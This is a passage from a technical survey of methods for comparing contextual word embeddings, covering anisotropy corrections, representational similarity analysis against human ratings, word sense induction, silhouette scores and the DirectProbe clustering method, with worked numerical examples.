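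Gessler and Schneider's rare-sense scores, which also come from raw last-layer cosine, rank these four models in the same order as the table, from least to most anisotropic. Four models are too few to establish a link between anisotropy and the scores, and GPT-2 is also at a disadvantage because it can't use later words as context. The matching order is consistent with the large gains that RoBERTa and XLNet made after light fine-tuning. Repeating the ranking with corrected vectors would be a more direct test.

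### Word frequency and shared wording

How often a word occurs also affects where its vector lies. *All-but-the-top*, a 2018 paper by Mu and Viswanath, found that fixed word embeddings share a large average vector and a few dominant directions. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), these shared parts encode word frequency rather than meaning. Two words could therefore have high cosine similarity partly because they are equally common.

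*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked each token's layer-0 vector across saved versions of a model during training and measured the vector's average distance from its own centroid. In the decoders Pythia and SmolLM2, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so common tokens tended to move less than rare ones. The correlation was weak in the encoder EuroBERT, at −0.2 for the smaller version and 0.1 for the larger. These results show that frequency shapes the input to the later layers, but they do not show how much it changes the cosine similarity between contextual embeddings.

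Shared wording is a more direct problem for tests of meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that reuses its words but changes the meaning. For example, a triplet could be "a dog chases a cat", "a cat flees from a dog" and "a cat chases a dog". A model passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

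Rizwan and colleagues tested every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, as well as two models trained to produce embeddings. Distractors misled the models at all depths, though less often in the later layers. The two embedding models were almost perfect when the distractor changed a named entity, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a color, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Failures were most common around the middle layers, where a trained probe was also least accurate at recovering the identity of individual tokens. A layer can therefore carry less information about exact words and still place sentences with shared wording close together.

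These tests compared whole sentences, using either the average of the token vectors or the last token's vector, so they do not measure how well a model separates the senses of one word. But they show that the confusion of wording with meaning in BERT's rankings also occurs in newer and larger models.

### Which distortions cancel within a ranking

A similarity ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change it. Subtracting Ethayarajh's random-pair average, for instance, leaves a ranking the same, but it matters a great deal when researchers compare scores between layers or models.

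A coordinate that is constant across all vectors cancels under one condition. Let c be its value, and suppose that the remaining parts of the two vectors both have length r and form an angle θ. Then

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{c^2+r^2\cos\theta}{c^2+r^2}$$

This score rises whenever cos θ rises, so the uses stay in the same order even when their scores are close together. With c = 10 and r = 1, as in the opening example, every score falls between 0.98 and 1.

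If the remaining parts differ in length, the order can change. Take the query (10, 1, 0) and two stored uses, (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Without the constant first coordinate, the first use has a cosine of 1 with the query and the second has a cosine of 0. With that coordinate included, the cosines are 0.93 and 0.99, so the second use ranks first. The constant coordinate favors uses that lie close to the average vector, whatever their direction from it.

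Coordinates that vary between uses of the same word do not cancel. If a coordinate is sensitive to the first position in the input, a query that begins with the target word will retrieve other sentence-initial uses, regardless of sense. Shared wording around the target has a similar effect. The effect of word frequency should mostly cancel, because the query and the stored uses are the same word, but different forms of a lemma, such as "danced" and "dancing", can have different frequencies. Tests that compare different words do not benefit from any of this cancellation.

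### Four corrections and what they may delete

Mean-centring subtracts the average vector μ of a sample of embeddings:

$$x'=x-\mu$$

Centring subtracts the mean vector, which removes whatever all the vectors share. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped embeddings from the small decoder Pythia-160m into clusters. Centring reduced the average cosine similarity between the cluster centroids from 0.362 to 0.002.

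Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σ over the sample:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

All coordinates then vary equally, so none can dominate just because its values are spread more widely.

Mu and Viswanath's method, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and then removes the top principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. If these directions are $u_1,\dots,u_D$, the corrected vector is

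$$x'=(x-\mu)-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(u_i\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,u_i$$

Mu and Viswanath suggest removing about one component for every 100 coordinates, which is seven for BERT.

Rank correlation changes the comparison and leaves the embedding space as it is. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within its own vector, from 1 for the smallest to d for the largest, then computes the Pearson correlation of the two lists of ranks (Spearman's ρ). XLNet's value of 180 becomes rank d, only one above the next-largest coordinate. Unlike the other corrections, rank correlation needs no sample of other embeddings.

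A small example shows how the first three differ. Suppose a model has only four vectors, (10, ±3, ±1). The first coordinate is constant, the second depends on the word's position, and the third depends on its sense. Let a = (10, 3, 1), b = (10, 3, −1) and c = (10, −3, 1). Then a has the same position as b and the same sense as c.

| | Cosine of a and b (same position) | Cosine of a and c (same sense) |
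|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Mean-centred | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Standardised | 0 | 0 |
| Centred, top component removed | −1 | 1 |

Centring sets the constant coordinate to 0, where it stays, but position still dominates because it varies more than sense. Standardising gives position and sense equal weight, which produces a tie. Removing the top component deletes position and leaves only sense. If the second coordinate had encoded sense and the third position, this step would have deleted the sense information the researcher was looking for.

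Timkey and van Schijndel compared the four corrections by how closely the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardising did best and improved every layer except BERT's early ones. Centring alone helped most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary too much. Rank correlation helped in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising or all-but-the-top. All-but-the-top generally worked well, but its results depended heavily on the number of components removed. Removing one component was better than removing seven in RoBERTa's last layer, while no number helped significantly in GPT-2's last layer.

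Each correction can also destroy or exaggerate information. Standardising enlarges coordinates that barely vary, some of which may contain only noise. Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between coordinates. The effect of centring depends on which sample is averaged. If most of a word's stored uses share one sense, the average lies near that sense. Subtracting it leaves those uses with short vectors whose directions reflect small, perhaps accidental differences.

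Cosine then ignores how short these vectors are. After centring, the pairs (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), and (10, 1) and (10, −1), both have a cosine of −1, although the members of the first pair are ten times closer together. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) found that this can reverse a real result. When researchers compare two groups of texts and one lies nearer the overall average, centring and then rescaling to equal length exaggerates the differences within that group. The paper recommends measures that skip the rescaling, such as the squared distance of each text from its group's centroid.

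A corrected test is still parameter-free, but the researcher also has to choose a correction, a sample and perhaps a number of components. Corrections don't always help. In the dialogue models that Sun and colleagues tested, neither centring nor all-but-the-top closed the gap between cosine neighbours and linear probes.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

Before 2024, the leading explanation for anisotropy in transformers such as BERT, GPT-2 and Llama was the way they learn rare tokens. At each training step, a language model raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so training keeps pushing their vectors in the same direction, and the whole embedding space shifts with them.

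In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this explanation by measuring random-pair cosines in language models that read characters or bytes. These models should largely avoid the problem because they have few rare symbols. All of them had at least one clearly anisotropic layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic. Speech transformers and most image transformers were also anisotropic, and the average cosine in the speech models was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional image networks, which do not use attention, were close to isotropic.

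Godey and colleagues also passed random inputs through a single untrained transformer block and found that the outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were. When the researchers added the same vector to every input, attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. During BERT's training, the vectors that attention compares drifted along a common line as attention sharpened. Godey and colleagues suggest that training rewards sharp attention and that anisotropy follows from it.

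This is good evidence that rare words are not the only cause, but the claim in the title goes further. Attention is not necessary for anisotropy, and it does not always produce it. One of the image transformers that Godey and colleagues tested, MiT, was isotropic. ELMo, which uses recurrent networks and has no self-attention, was anisotropic in Ethayarajh's measurements. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Mamba-130M, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The average cosine between its raw states is 0.9999, equivalent to an angle of less than one degree.

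Training can also change anisotropy while the basic architecture stays the same. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Sheared-Llama-1.3B. Further training that let the model use context on both sides of a word raised the random-pair cosine at every layer. Adding supervised contrastive learning, which pulls matching sentences together and pushes others apart, raised it further. Unsupervised contrastive learning lowered it.

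Bernas and colleagues propose that anisotropy arises from both training and architecture. They argue that frequent tokens stay close to their average positions, so learning mostly strengthens the few directions along which nearby vectors already vary, and that attention amplifies this effect. To test this, they identified such directions from the early activations of ten language models and measured the size of the training updates along them. Early in training, the updates were often at least ten times stronger along these directions than along an equal number of others. The difference was smaller late in training and in encoders. Because the experiment measured anisotropy in the updates, the link to anisotropy in the final embeddings is still partly an inference.

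High anisotropy does not necessarily make embeddings worse for other purposes. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the Llama versions with supervised contrastive training were the most anisotropic, but trained probes generally did best on them. A probe can learn to ignore a large component that all the embeddings share, while raw cosine similarity includes it in every comparison.

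## Comparing similarity scores with human judgments and across layers

Because models differ in anisotropy, a single cosine similarity is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers can compute the similarity of many pairs and check whether the scores correlate with an outside standard, such as human ratings of the same pairs. A uniformly high baseline does not affect this comparison, but distortions that change the ranking of pairs, such as those caused by a few dominant coordinates, still do.

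### Representational similarity analysis

The general form of this comparison is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to compare patterns of brain activity. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set of items, such as words or sentences.
2. Use the embeddings to compute the similarity of every pair of items.
3. Obtain a similarity for every pair from a second source, such as human raters, another model or a linguistic hypothesis.
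4. Correlate the two tables, counting each pair once.

RSA does not compare the coordinates of the two sources directly, so the sources can have different numbers of dimensions, and one of them need not consist of vectors.

This example compares four uses of "bank" in pairs: (A) "The muddy bank gave way", (B) "They fished from the bank", (C) "The local bank gave her a loan" and (D) "He works at a bank". There are six pairs. The scores below are invented, and the human ratings of relatedness range from 1 to 5.

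| Pair | Cosine | Rank | Human rating | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B (both river) | 0.82 | 1 | 4.6 | 2 | 1 |
| C–D (both money) | 0.74 | 3 | 4.8 | 1 | 4 |
| A–C | 0.77 | 2 | 1.6 | 3 | 1 |
| B–C | 0.66 | 4 | 1.4 | 4 | 0 |
| A–D | 0.61 | 5 | 1.2 | 5 | 0 |
| B–D | 0.58 | 6 | 1.1 | 6 | 0 |

With m pairs and rank differences d, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 6}{6\times 35}=0.83$$

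The correlation is high even though the model makes a clear mistake. It places A and C, which share the word "gave" but use "bank" in different senses, closer together than the two uses of "bank" in the money sense.

The six scores are not independent, because each sentence appears in three pairs. An ordinary significance test for a correlation would therefore overstate the evidence. Researchers usually resample or shuffle the sentences instead.

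### Testing grammatical links in BERT

In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) used RSA to find which other words in a sentence affect a word's embedding. They generated sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly", where "doctors" is the subject of "are" and "cars" is not. Any noun could fill either position, and the two nouns were always both singular or both plural.

Lepori and McCoy made a table of the similarities between BERT's last-layer vectors for "is" or "are" in different sentences. They compared it with three tables built from GloVe's fixed word vectors. For these, they represented each sentence by joining the verb's GloVe vector to that of one noun, which was the subject in the first table, the other noun in the sentence in the second, and a random noun from outside the sentence in the third. If the subject affects the verb's embedding most, verbs with similar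 subjects should have similar BERT vectors, and the subject table should match BERT's most closely.

A second experiment tested pronouns. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", "himself" refers to the politician. If "him" replaces "himself", the pronoun can't refer to the politician and refers to the person instead. The results below are average correlations over 100 samples of 200 sentences each.

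| Embedding tested | Table with the linked noun | Table with the other noun | Table with a random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, after a phrase such as "by the cars" | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| Verb, after a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| "himself" and similar pronouns | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| "him" and similar pronouns | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

The linked noun gives a better fit than the other noun every time, but only by 0.011 to 0.046. In the verb sentences, the subject is always the first noun, so a general preference for first nouns would produce the same result. The pronoun sentences rule this out, because "himself" refers to the second noun and "him" to the first.

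Every difference was statistically significant, but each set contained fewer than 1,900 sentences, so the average sentence appeared in about eleven of the 100 samples. The tests therefore show that the differences are stable within these artificial sentences, though they are much weaker evidence about ordinary text.

Lepori and McCoy also compared whole-sentence vectors with tables for single types of word. The main verb fitted best in all four kinds of sentence, with correlations from 0.218 to 0.313. No other type of word had a correlation above 0.185. This agrees with dependency grammar, which treats the main verb as the head of the sentence. The object fitted better than the subject, and Lepori and McCoy could not explain why.

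They had less success with trained classifiers. They gave a logistic regression classifier BERT's vector for the verb and the GloVe vector for another word in the sentence, and trained it to decide whether that word was the subject. It did no better than always answering "no". But logistic regression adds a score for the verb's vector to one for the word's, so it cannot check whether the two match. Any noun could be the subject or the other noun, so this classifier could hardly have succeeded, whatever BERT's vectors contained.

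### Comparing a model's embeddings with its word associations

The second table can also come from the model's own answers. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave two tasks from psychology to eight instruction-tuned decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Both tasks used the same 5,000 common English nouns as cues.

In the forced-choice task, the model was given a cue with 16 other nouns and selected the two most related to it. After 313 rounds, each cue had appeared with every other noun exactly once. In the free-association task, the model generated five words associated with a cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. The two tasks produced more than 17.5 million trials.

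Schiekiera and colleagues built the behavioural table by counting how often each cue led to each response, giving less weight to responses that were common for all cues, and computing the cosine similarity between each pair of cues' responses. For the other table, they took hidden states from every layer above layer 0, subtracted the average vector, and computed cosine similarities.

They also measured nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the share of a word's k closest neighbours in one table that are also among its k closest in the other. The results below are averages over the eight models. The comparison with other models' hidden states shows how much structure the models share.

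| Compared with hidden states | Correlation | Overlap, k = 5 | Overlap, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' hidden states | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText (fixed word vectors) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 | below 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The overlap expected by chance is 0.001 for k = 5 and 0.04 for k = 200, so even the lowest figures at k = 5 are far above chance. Free association has less than half the correlation of forced choice, but the two tasks have almost the same overlap for the five closest neighbours. Two cues can look similar in free association only if they produce some of the same responses, and most pairs share few. The task can therefore identify a word's closest neighbours while giving little information about the order of the rest.

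Much of the agreement is shared across models. Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted a model's hidden-state similarities for unseen words. FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states together explained 56.9% of the variance, and adding both kinds of association raised this only to 58.7%. The gain was larger in some cases, such as 15.9 points for Gemma 2 9B when its vectors were averages over natural sentences. Fitting the regression trains weights, so this step is not parameter-free. Schiekiera and colleagues point out that none of these comparisons shows that the measured hidden states cause the model's answers.

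### Human ratings of similarity in context

Context can change a word's meaning by degrees, which sense labels don't capture because two uses either share a label or don't. "Butter" is closer to "vegetable oil" in a sentence about frying than in one about dairy farming, although its dictionary sense is the same. *CoSimLex* (Armendariz, Purver and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of such graded differences in English, Croatian, Slovene and Finnish. Each entry has two words and two Wikipedia passages that contain both, and people rated how similar the words were in each passage.

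In an earlier dataset, Stanford Contextual Word Similarity, individual annotators had an average correlation of 0.52 with the mean of the others, while word2vec, which ignores context, reached 0.65. Armendariz and colleagues suspected that annotators had ignored the context and looked only at the two words, which were in bold. Their own annotators first read the passage without highlighting and wrote down two words it brought to mind, and agreement rose to 0.77.

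In the English part, "water" and "ice" average 2.57 in one passage and 8.13 in the other, on a scale up to 10. The ratings differ significantly between passages for 208 of the 341 English pairs. CoSimLex scores a model in two ways. One is the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the ratings, on which even fixed embeddings can do well. The other compares the changes between passages. If the human rating of pair i changes by x and the model's similarity by y, the score is

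$$\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two lists of changes. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it does not subtract the averages, because they depend on which passage comes first. Fixed embeddings predict no change, so they score zero.

Large changes affect this score the most. The human ratings change by +5.56 for "water" and "ice", −2.54 for "arm" and "neck", and +3.34 for "mother" and "guardian". A model with changes of +0.10, +0.02 and +0.05 for the same pairs would score 0.85, even though its change for "arm" and "neck" is in the wrong direction.

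Armendariz and colleagues used ELMo and BERT to find passages for CoSimLex in which each word pair looked especially similar or dissimilar, and human experts chose from these. ELMo and BERT may therefore perform differently on CoSimLex than they would on randomly chosen passages.

### Which layers separate word senses

Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, compared human ratings with every layer of a model. They wrote 812 pairs of short sentences for 102 Spanish nouns, usually changing only one modifier. For example, *aceite* ("oil") appears with the words for olive, cooking, motor and car. A group of 131 native speakers rated how related the noun's meanings were in each pair, from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 4.35 for pairs with the same sense and 2.11 for pairs with different senses.

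The main model was BETO, a Spanish version of BERT with 12 layers. Cosine distance distinguished same-sense pairs from different-sense pairs best in layer 6. It matched the human ratings best in layer 12, where the rank correlation was −0.61, negative because a greater distance should mean a lower rating. Distance in layer 7 explained 35% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 36% in layer 12, so the later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones.

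Agreement with human ratings rose through the layers and then levelled off in BERT and RoBERTa models, but fell again in the last layers of ALBERT models. The same difference appeared, though weaker, in a follow-up on English models. None of the 12 Spanish and multilingual models matched the agreement between individual people, which averaged 0.77.

The models also make a consistent error that the correlation with ratings doesn't show. When Rivière and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict human ratings from cosine distance, all 12 models underestimated the relatedness of same-sense pairs and overestimated that of different-sense pairs. Any imperfect predictor does this to some extent, because its predictions lie closer to the average than the true values do. The same-or-different label provides stronger evidence. It alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, and adding it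 to BETO's distances raised the explained share from 36% to 66%. People evidently respond to a boundary between senses that BETO's distances only partly reflect. GPT-4 Turbo, asked directly for ratings, reached a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings but made errors in the same direction.

The models' distances matched human ratings better when each sentence ended in a full stop, especially in the RoBERTa family. The use of raw cosine similarity may be part of the reason, because the English RoBERTa has dominant coordinates that respond strongly to full stops.

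For decoders, the best layers are often earlier. Liu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2 on Word-in-Context, a dataset for testing whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that sense information peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32, measured by cosine similarity corrected for anisotropy. That is about a fifth to a quarter of the way through the model, whereas BETO's best layer for separating senses is halfway through. Scott and colleagues found that two senses separate in the middle layers and then partly reconverge, which is another reason not to test only a decoder's last layer.

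However, the vectors at this peak cannot include information from words later in the sentence. Feng and colleagues trained probes on five-word sentences and found that they predicted properties of a later word poorly from base Llama's vectors, but well from BERT's vectors at any position. Rivière and colleagues tested only encoders for this reason, since Spanish modifiers normally follow the noun.

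The best layer also depends on the text around the word. When Schiekiera and colleagues placed a noun in a prompt about its meaning or in a task prompt, hidden states matched forced-choice answers best about 30% of the way through the model. When they averaged the noun's vectors over 50 natural sentences, the best match came about 72% of the way through. They suggest that averaging mixes different senses and topics, which weakens the information about the word itself.

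*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026) uses trained probes and reports that lexical identity, meaning which word a vector belongs to, is prominent in early layers and weakens with depth. This change may contribute to the profiles above. Two uses of "bank" are the same word, so they should look similar in early layers whatever their senses.

### Grouping uses into senses without labels

If the senses of a word form separate groups, a clustering algorithm should be able to find them without labels. This task is called word sense induction. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) tested it on nouns, verbs and adjectives from SemCor. Its test set keeps the natural mixture of words with one sense and words with several, while earlier test sets contained mostly words with several.

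The score, called B-cubed F, is high when clusters are both pure and complete. For each use of a word, precision is the share of its cluster that has the same sense, and recall is the share of uses with that sense that are in the cluster. Suppose a word has nine uses of one sense and one use of another. Putting all ten in one cluster gives an average precision of 0.82 and an average recall of 1, so F is 0.90. If an algorithm instead isolates the rare use but splits the common sense into groups of five and four, average precision rises to 1, but average recall drops to 0.56 and F falls to 0.71.

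Mosolova and colleagues found that putting all uses of each word in a single cluster scored 73.6. Clustering vectors from the large version of BERT scored 71.1, and PolyLM, the best earlier system, scored 73.0. The researchers also asked language models to sort all the uses of a word by sense. GPT-4o scored 66.9, Llama 3.3 70B 64.2 and Llama 3.1 8B 59.7. These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

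No method that worked without a dictionary or sense labels beat the single cluster overall, though some came close. On verbs, which have the most senses, BERT scored 65.8 and the single cluster 65.7. When the clustering also included up to 150 unlabelled examples of each word, BERT's overall score rose to 73.6 and tied with the single cluster. On a separate test set, the same system scored 74.0 and the single cluster 74.4.

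Choosing the number of clusters is part of the difficulty. Using the number of senses in Wiktionary, an online dictionary, consistently worked better than setting it algorithmically. The best system also used Wiktionary's examples to train the embeddings and guide the clustering, and scored 76.0 on the test set. The negative result therefore applies to the whole procedure and does not show that BERT's vectors lack sense information.

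Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024), in *To Word Senses and Beyond*, reported better results on nouns with at least ten uses in SemCor. They clustered the uses of each noun, averaged the vectors in each cluster, then clustered these averages across the vocabulary. This can group uses of "trial" and "test" that both mean a challenge. The second step also improved the grouping of each noun's own uses, with a B-cubed F of about 80% averaged over nouns. Mosolova and colleagues object that this score gives every noun equal weight, however often it occurs, while their own counts every use.

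### The silhouette coefficient and bridge forms

The silhouette coefficient measures how well a given set of groups matches the distances between vectors, so it needs no clustering algorithm. For a vector i, let a(i) be its average distance to the rest of its group, and b(i) its average distance to the nearest other group. Then

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),b(i))}$$

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when a vector is closer to its own group, and 0 when both distances are equal. Averaging it over all vectors gives one score for a layer.

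Marques and colleagues built a toolkit that computes this score for "bridge forms", words that appear in several subjects with a different sense in each. For example, "current" is used for electric currents in physics, current accounts in economics and ocean currents in geography. The toolkit collects article introductions from chosen Wikipedia categories, takes the first use of the word in each, and groups the uses by subject. It then computes the silhouette from cosine distances at every layer.

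It compares two subjects at a time because b(i) depends only on the nearest other group. Suppose a physics use of "current" has an average distance of 0.20 from other physics uses, 0.25 from geography uses and 0.80 from economics uses. With all three subjects together, its silhouette is (0.25 − 0.20) / 0.25 = 0.20, which doesn't reflect its clear separation from economics. Comparing physics with economics alone gives (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.75. An economics use far from both other groups would still score well, so pooling the three subjects would make economics look distinct and physics look poorly defined.

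At layer 0, all uses of the word should have nearly the same vector and the silhouette should be close to 0, which provides a check on the data. The check can fail when a model is case-sensitive, because the toolkit's search ignores case and "Current" may have a different stored vector from "current".

Marques and colleagues present the toolkit as an instrument and report no findings about any model. They note that it has no significance test and no minimum number of uses, and that subject area is only a stand-in for sense. The last limit matters most when interpreting a high score, because physics and economics articles differ in topic even when a word means the same in both. Running the toolkit on a word such as "year" would show how much separation topic produces by itself.

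### When two tables agree for another reason

The same problem affects every comparison with an outside standard. In the four "bank" sentences, the pairs that share a topic are the same pairs that share a sense, so a correlation could not show which of the two the model's similarities reflect.

Lepori and McCoy's random-noun tables show how large such unrelated agreement can be. The tables contain no information about the other words in the sentence, but their correlations with BERT's vectors range from 0.440 to 0.691. Much of this probably comes from the target word itself, since every table separates "is" from "are" or one pronoun from another. The correlation for "him" and the noun it refers to is 0.726, only 0.035 higher than for the random noun, but reported alone it would have looked like strong evidence of a grammatical link.

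When researchers can measure the alternative explanation, they can remove its share with a partial correlation. Let a be the correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings, b the correlation between the similarities and the overlap in wording, and c the correlation between the ratings and that overlap. The partial correlation is then

$$\frac{a-bc}{\sqrt{1-b^2}\,\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

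Suppose the model's similarities correlate at 0.60 with the human ratings and 0.70 with wording overlap, and the ratings correlate at 0.50 with wording overlap. The partial correlation between the model's similarities and the ratings, controlling for overlap, is 0.40. This adjustment removes only the linear effect of wording, and only as well as the overlap measure captures wording.

Researchers can also change the vectors and recompute their similarities. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, a 2026 study of DeepSeek-V3, averaged the vectors of sentences that shared a grammatical structure and subtracted this average from a sentence's vector. This strongly affected the sentence's similarity to others with the same structure. Subtracting an average for shared meaning had a similar effect on sentences with matching meanings.

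## DirectProbe: grouping labelled embeddings

Similarity scores compare embeddings in pairs, but many linguistic properties are categories, such as noun and verb. If a model's embeddings encode a category, the embeddings of its members should occupy a separate region. DirectProbe uses labelled examples to find these regions, counts them and measures the gaps between them.

### Why one classifier can mislead

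Zhou and Srikumar developed DirectProbe partly because a probing classifier's accuracy can vary so much between training runs. They trained 21 classifiers to predict the semantic role of a preposition, such as whether it marks a possessor, and trained each one ten times on the same embeddings, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy varied most for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 256 units, applied to the large version of BERT. It ranged from 64.33% to 72.21%, a difference of 36 correct answers on a test set of 457.

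Logistic regression, the only linear probe among the 21, varied by at most 0.66 points on any of the five models tested. Random starting weights therefore hardly affect linear probes, though they are a problem for neural ones. But using only linear probes has a drawback, because different embeddings suit different classifiers. On the preposition task, logistic regression did best for four models, while a network with two hidden layers did best for the base version of BERT. Across all 25 combinations of five tasks and five models, the linear probe did best in only seven.

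### Version spaces

Zhou and Srikumar's solution is to consider every classifier that fits the labelled data. This set is called a version space, a term from a 1982 paper by Tom Mitchell. Let E be the function that turns a word in context into an embedding, D the labelled examples, and H all the classifiers under consideration. For a permitted error rate ε, the version space is

$$V_\epsilon(H,E,D)=\{h\in H \mid \mathrm{err}(h,E,D)\le\epsilon\}$$

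Here err is the share of the labelled examples that classifier h gets wrong. With ε = 0, the set contains only classifiers that label every example correctly.

Nobody can list all these classifiers, so DirectProbe studies the space they have in common. Each classifier must place its boundaries in the gaps between groups of examples with different labels. A wide gap leaves room for many boundaries, so Zhou and Srikumar expect wide gaps to make learning easier and help classifiers generalise to new examples.

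### The algorithm on five points

DirectProbe uses convex hulls. The convex hull of some points in the plane is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them, and the idea extends to any number of dimensions. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Treat every labelled example as a cluster.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, using the Euclidean distance between their centroids.
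3. Merge them, unless the convex hull of the merged cluster would overlap a cluster with a different label.
4. Repeat until no permitted merge remains.

Suppose three nouns have the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (6, 0), and two verbs have (3, 2) and (3, −2). The first two nouns are the closest pair, 1 apart, so they merge. The verbs are 4 apart and merge next. The centroid of the noun cluster is now (0.5, 0), which is 5.5 from the last noun. But a cluster of all three nouns would stretch from (0, 0) to (6, 0) and cross the line between the verbs at (3, 0). The algorithm rejects this merge and stops with three clusters for two labels.

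The result depends on the order of the merges. If the verbs were at (3, 3) and (3, −3), they would be 6 apart, so the nouns would merge first and the verbs would be left in two clusters instead. Because the algorithm always takes the closest pair, it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible number of clusters.

To check for overlap, DirectProbe looks for a flat boundary between two clusters C and C′. It asks a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, for a vector w and a number b such that

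$$w\cdot x+b\ge 1 \text{ for all } x\in C,\qquad w\cdot x+b\le -1 \text{ for all } x\in C'$$

If a solution exists, the hulls do not overlap. For the first noun cluster and the verbs, w = (−1, 0) with b = 2 is a solution.

Zhou and Srikumar take three measurements from the final clusters. The first is the number of clusters. If it equals the number of labels, each cluster contains all the examples of one label, and a flat boundary can separate each pair of labels. The second is the minimum distance, 2 in the example, which is the narrowest gap between two clusters with different labels. The third is nearest-cluster accuracy, the share of unseen test examples whose closest cluster has the right label.

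DirectProbe's nearest-cluster prediction can differ from that of a nearest-neighbour classifier. The point (2.5, 0) is closest to the noun at (1, 0), so a nearest-neighbour classifier would label it a noun. But it lies only 0.5 from the line between the two verbs, so DirectProbe would label it a verb.

To measure these distances, Zhou and Srikumar fit linear support vector machines (SVMs), which place a flat boundary as far as possible from the points on both sides. The distance between two clusters is twice the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. Each test example needs a separate SVM for every cluster, so DirectProbe fits many classifiers, but it uses them only to measure distances. Only one boundary leaves the widest gap between two groups, so random starting weights cannot affect the distance as they can affect a neural probe's results.

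### Results on five tasks

Zhou and Srikumar tested ELMo and the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on five tasks. Two concern the meaning of prepositions, and a third is part-of-speech tagging. The other two are naming the semantic relation between two nouns and naming the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. For these last two tasks, they represent each pair of words by joining the two vectors end to end. The table gives the results for the last layer of BERT-base.

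| Task | Labels | Clusters | Minimum distance | Nearest-cluster accuracy | Best of 21 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 46 | 46 | 0.778 | 76.58 | 77.48 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 40 | 0.333 | 86.21 | 86.30 |
| Part of speech | 17 | 17 | 0.301 | 93.59 | 94.11 |
| Semantic relation | 10 | 10 | 0.421 | 80.27 | 86.43 |
| Grammatical relation | 47 | 47 | 0.345 | 87.49 | 91.52 |

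Nearest-cluster accuracy almost matches the best trained classifier for single words but falls 4 to 6 points short for pairs. The other four models show the same pattern, and across all five the shortfall is 0.1 to 3.7 points on the single-word tasks and 4.0 to 8.8 on the pair tasks. The shortfall may be larger for pairs because Euclidean distance, unlike a trained classifier, cannot give more weight to the coordinates that matter for a relation, but Zhou and Srikumar did not test this. They found that nearest-cluster accuracy was always higher than the accuracy of a single nearest neighbour.

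Zhou and Srikumar also argue that nearest-cluster accuracy predicts how well the best classifier will do. The correlation between the two across the five models, calculated from their published scores, is at least 0.88 on four tasks. It is only about 0.54 on semantic relations, because ELMo has the worst trained classifier there but the third-best nearest-cluster accuracy. Five models is a small sample, and BERT-large comes last by both measures on the four tasks with high correlations.

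In BERT-base, the minimum distance and the accuracy of the best classifier both rise through the layers and then fall. However, the minimum distance predicts accuracy poorly across tasks. Preposition roles have the largest minimum distance in the table but the lowest accuracy.

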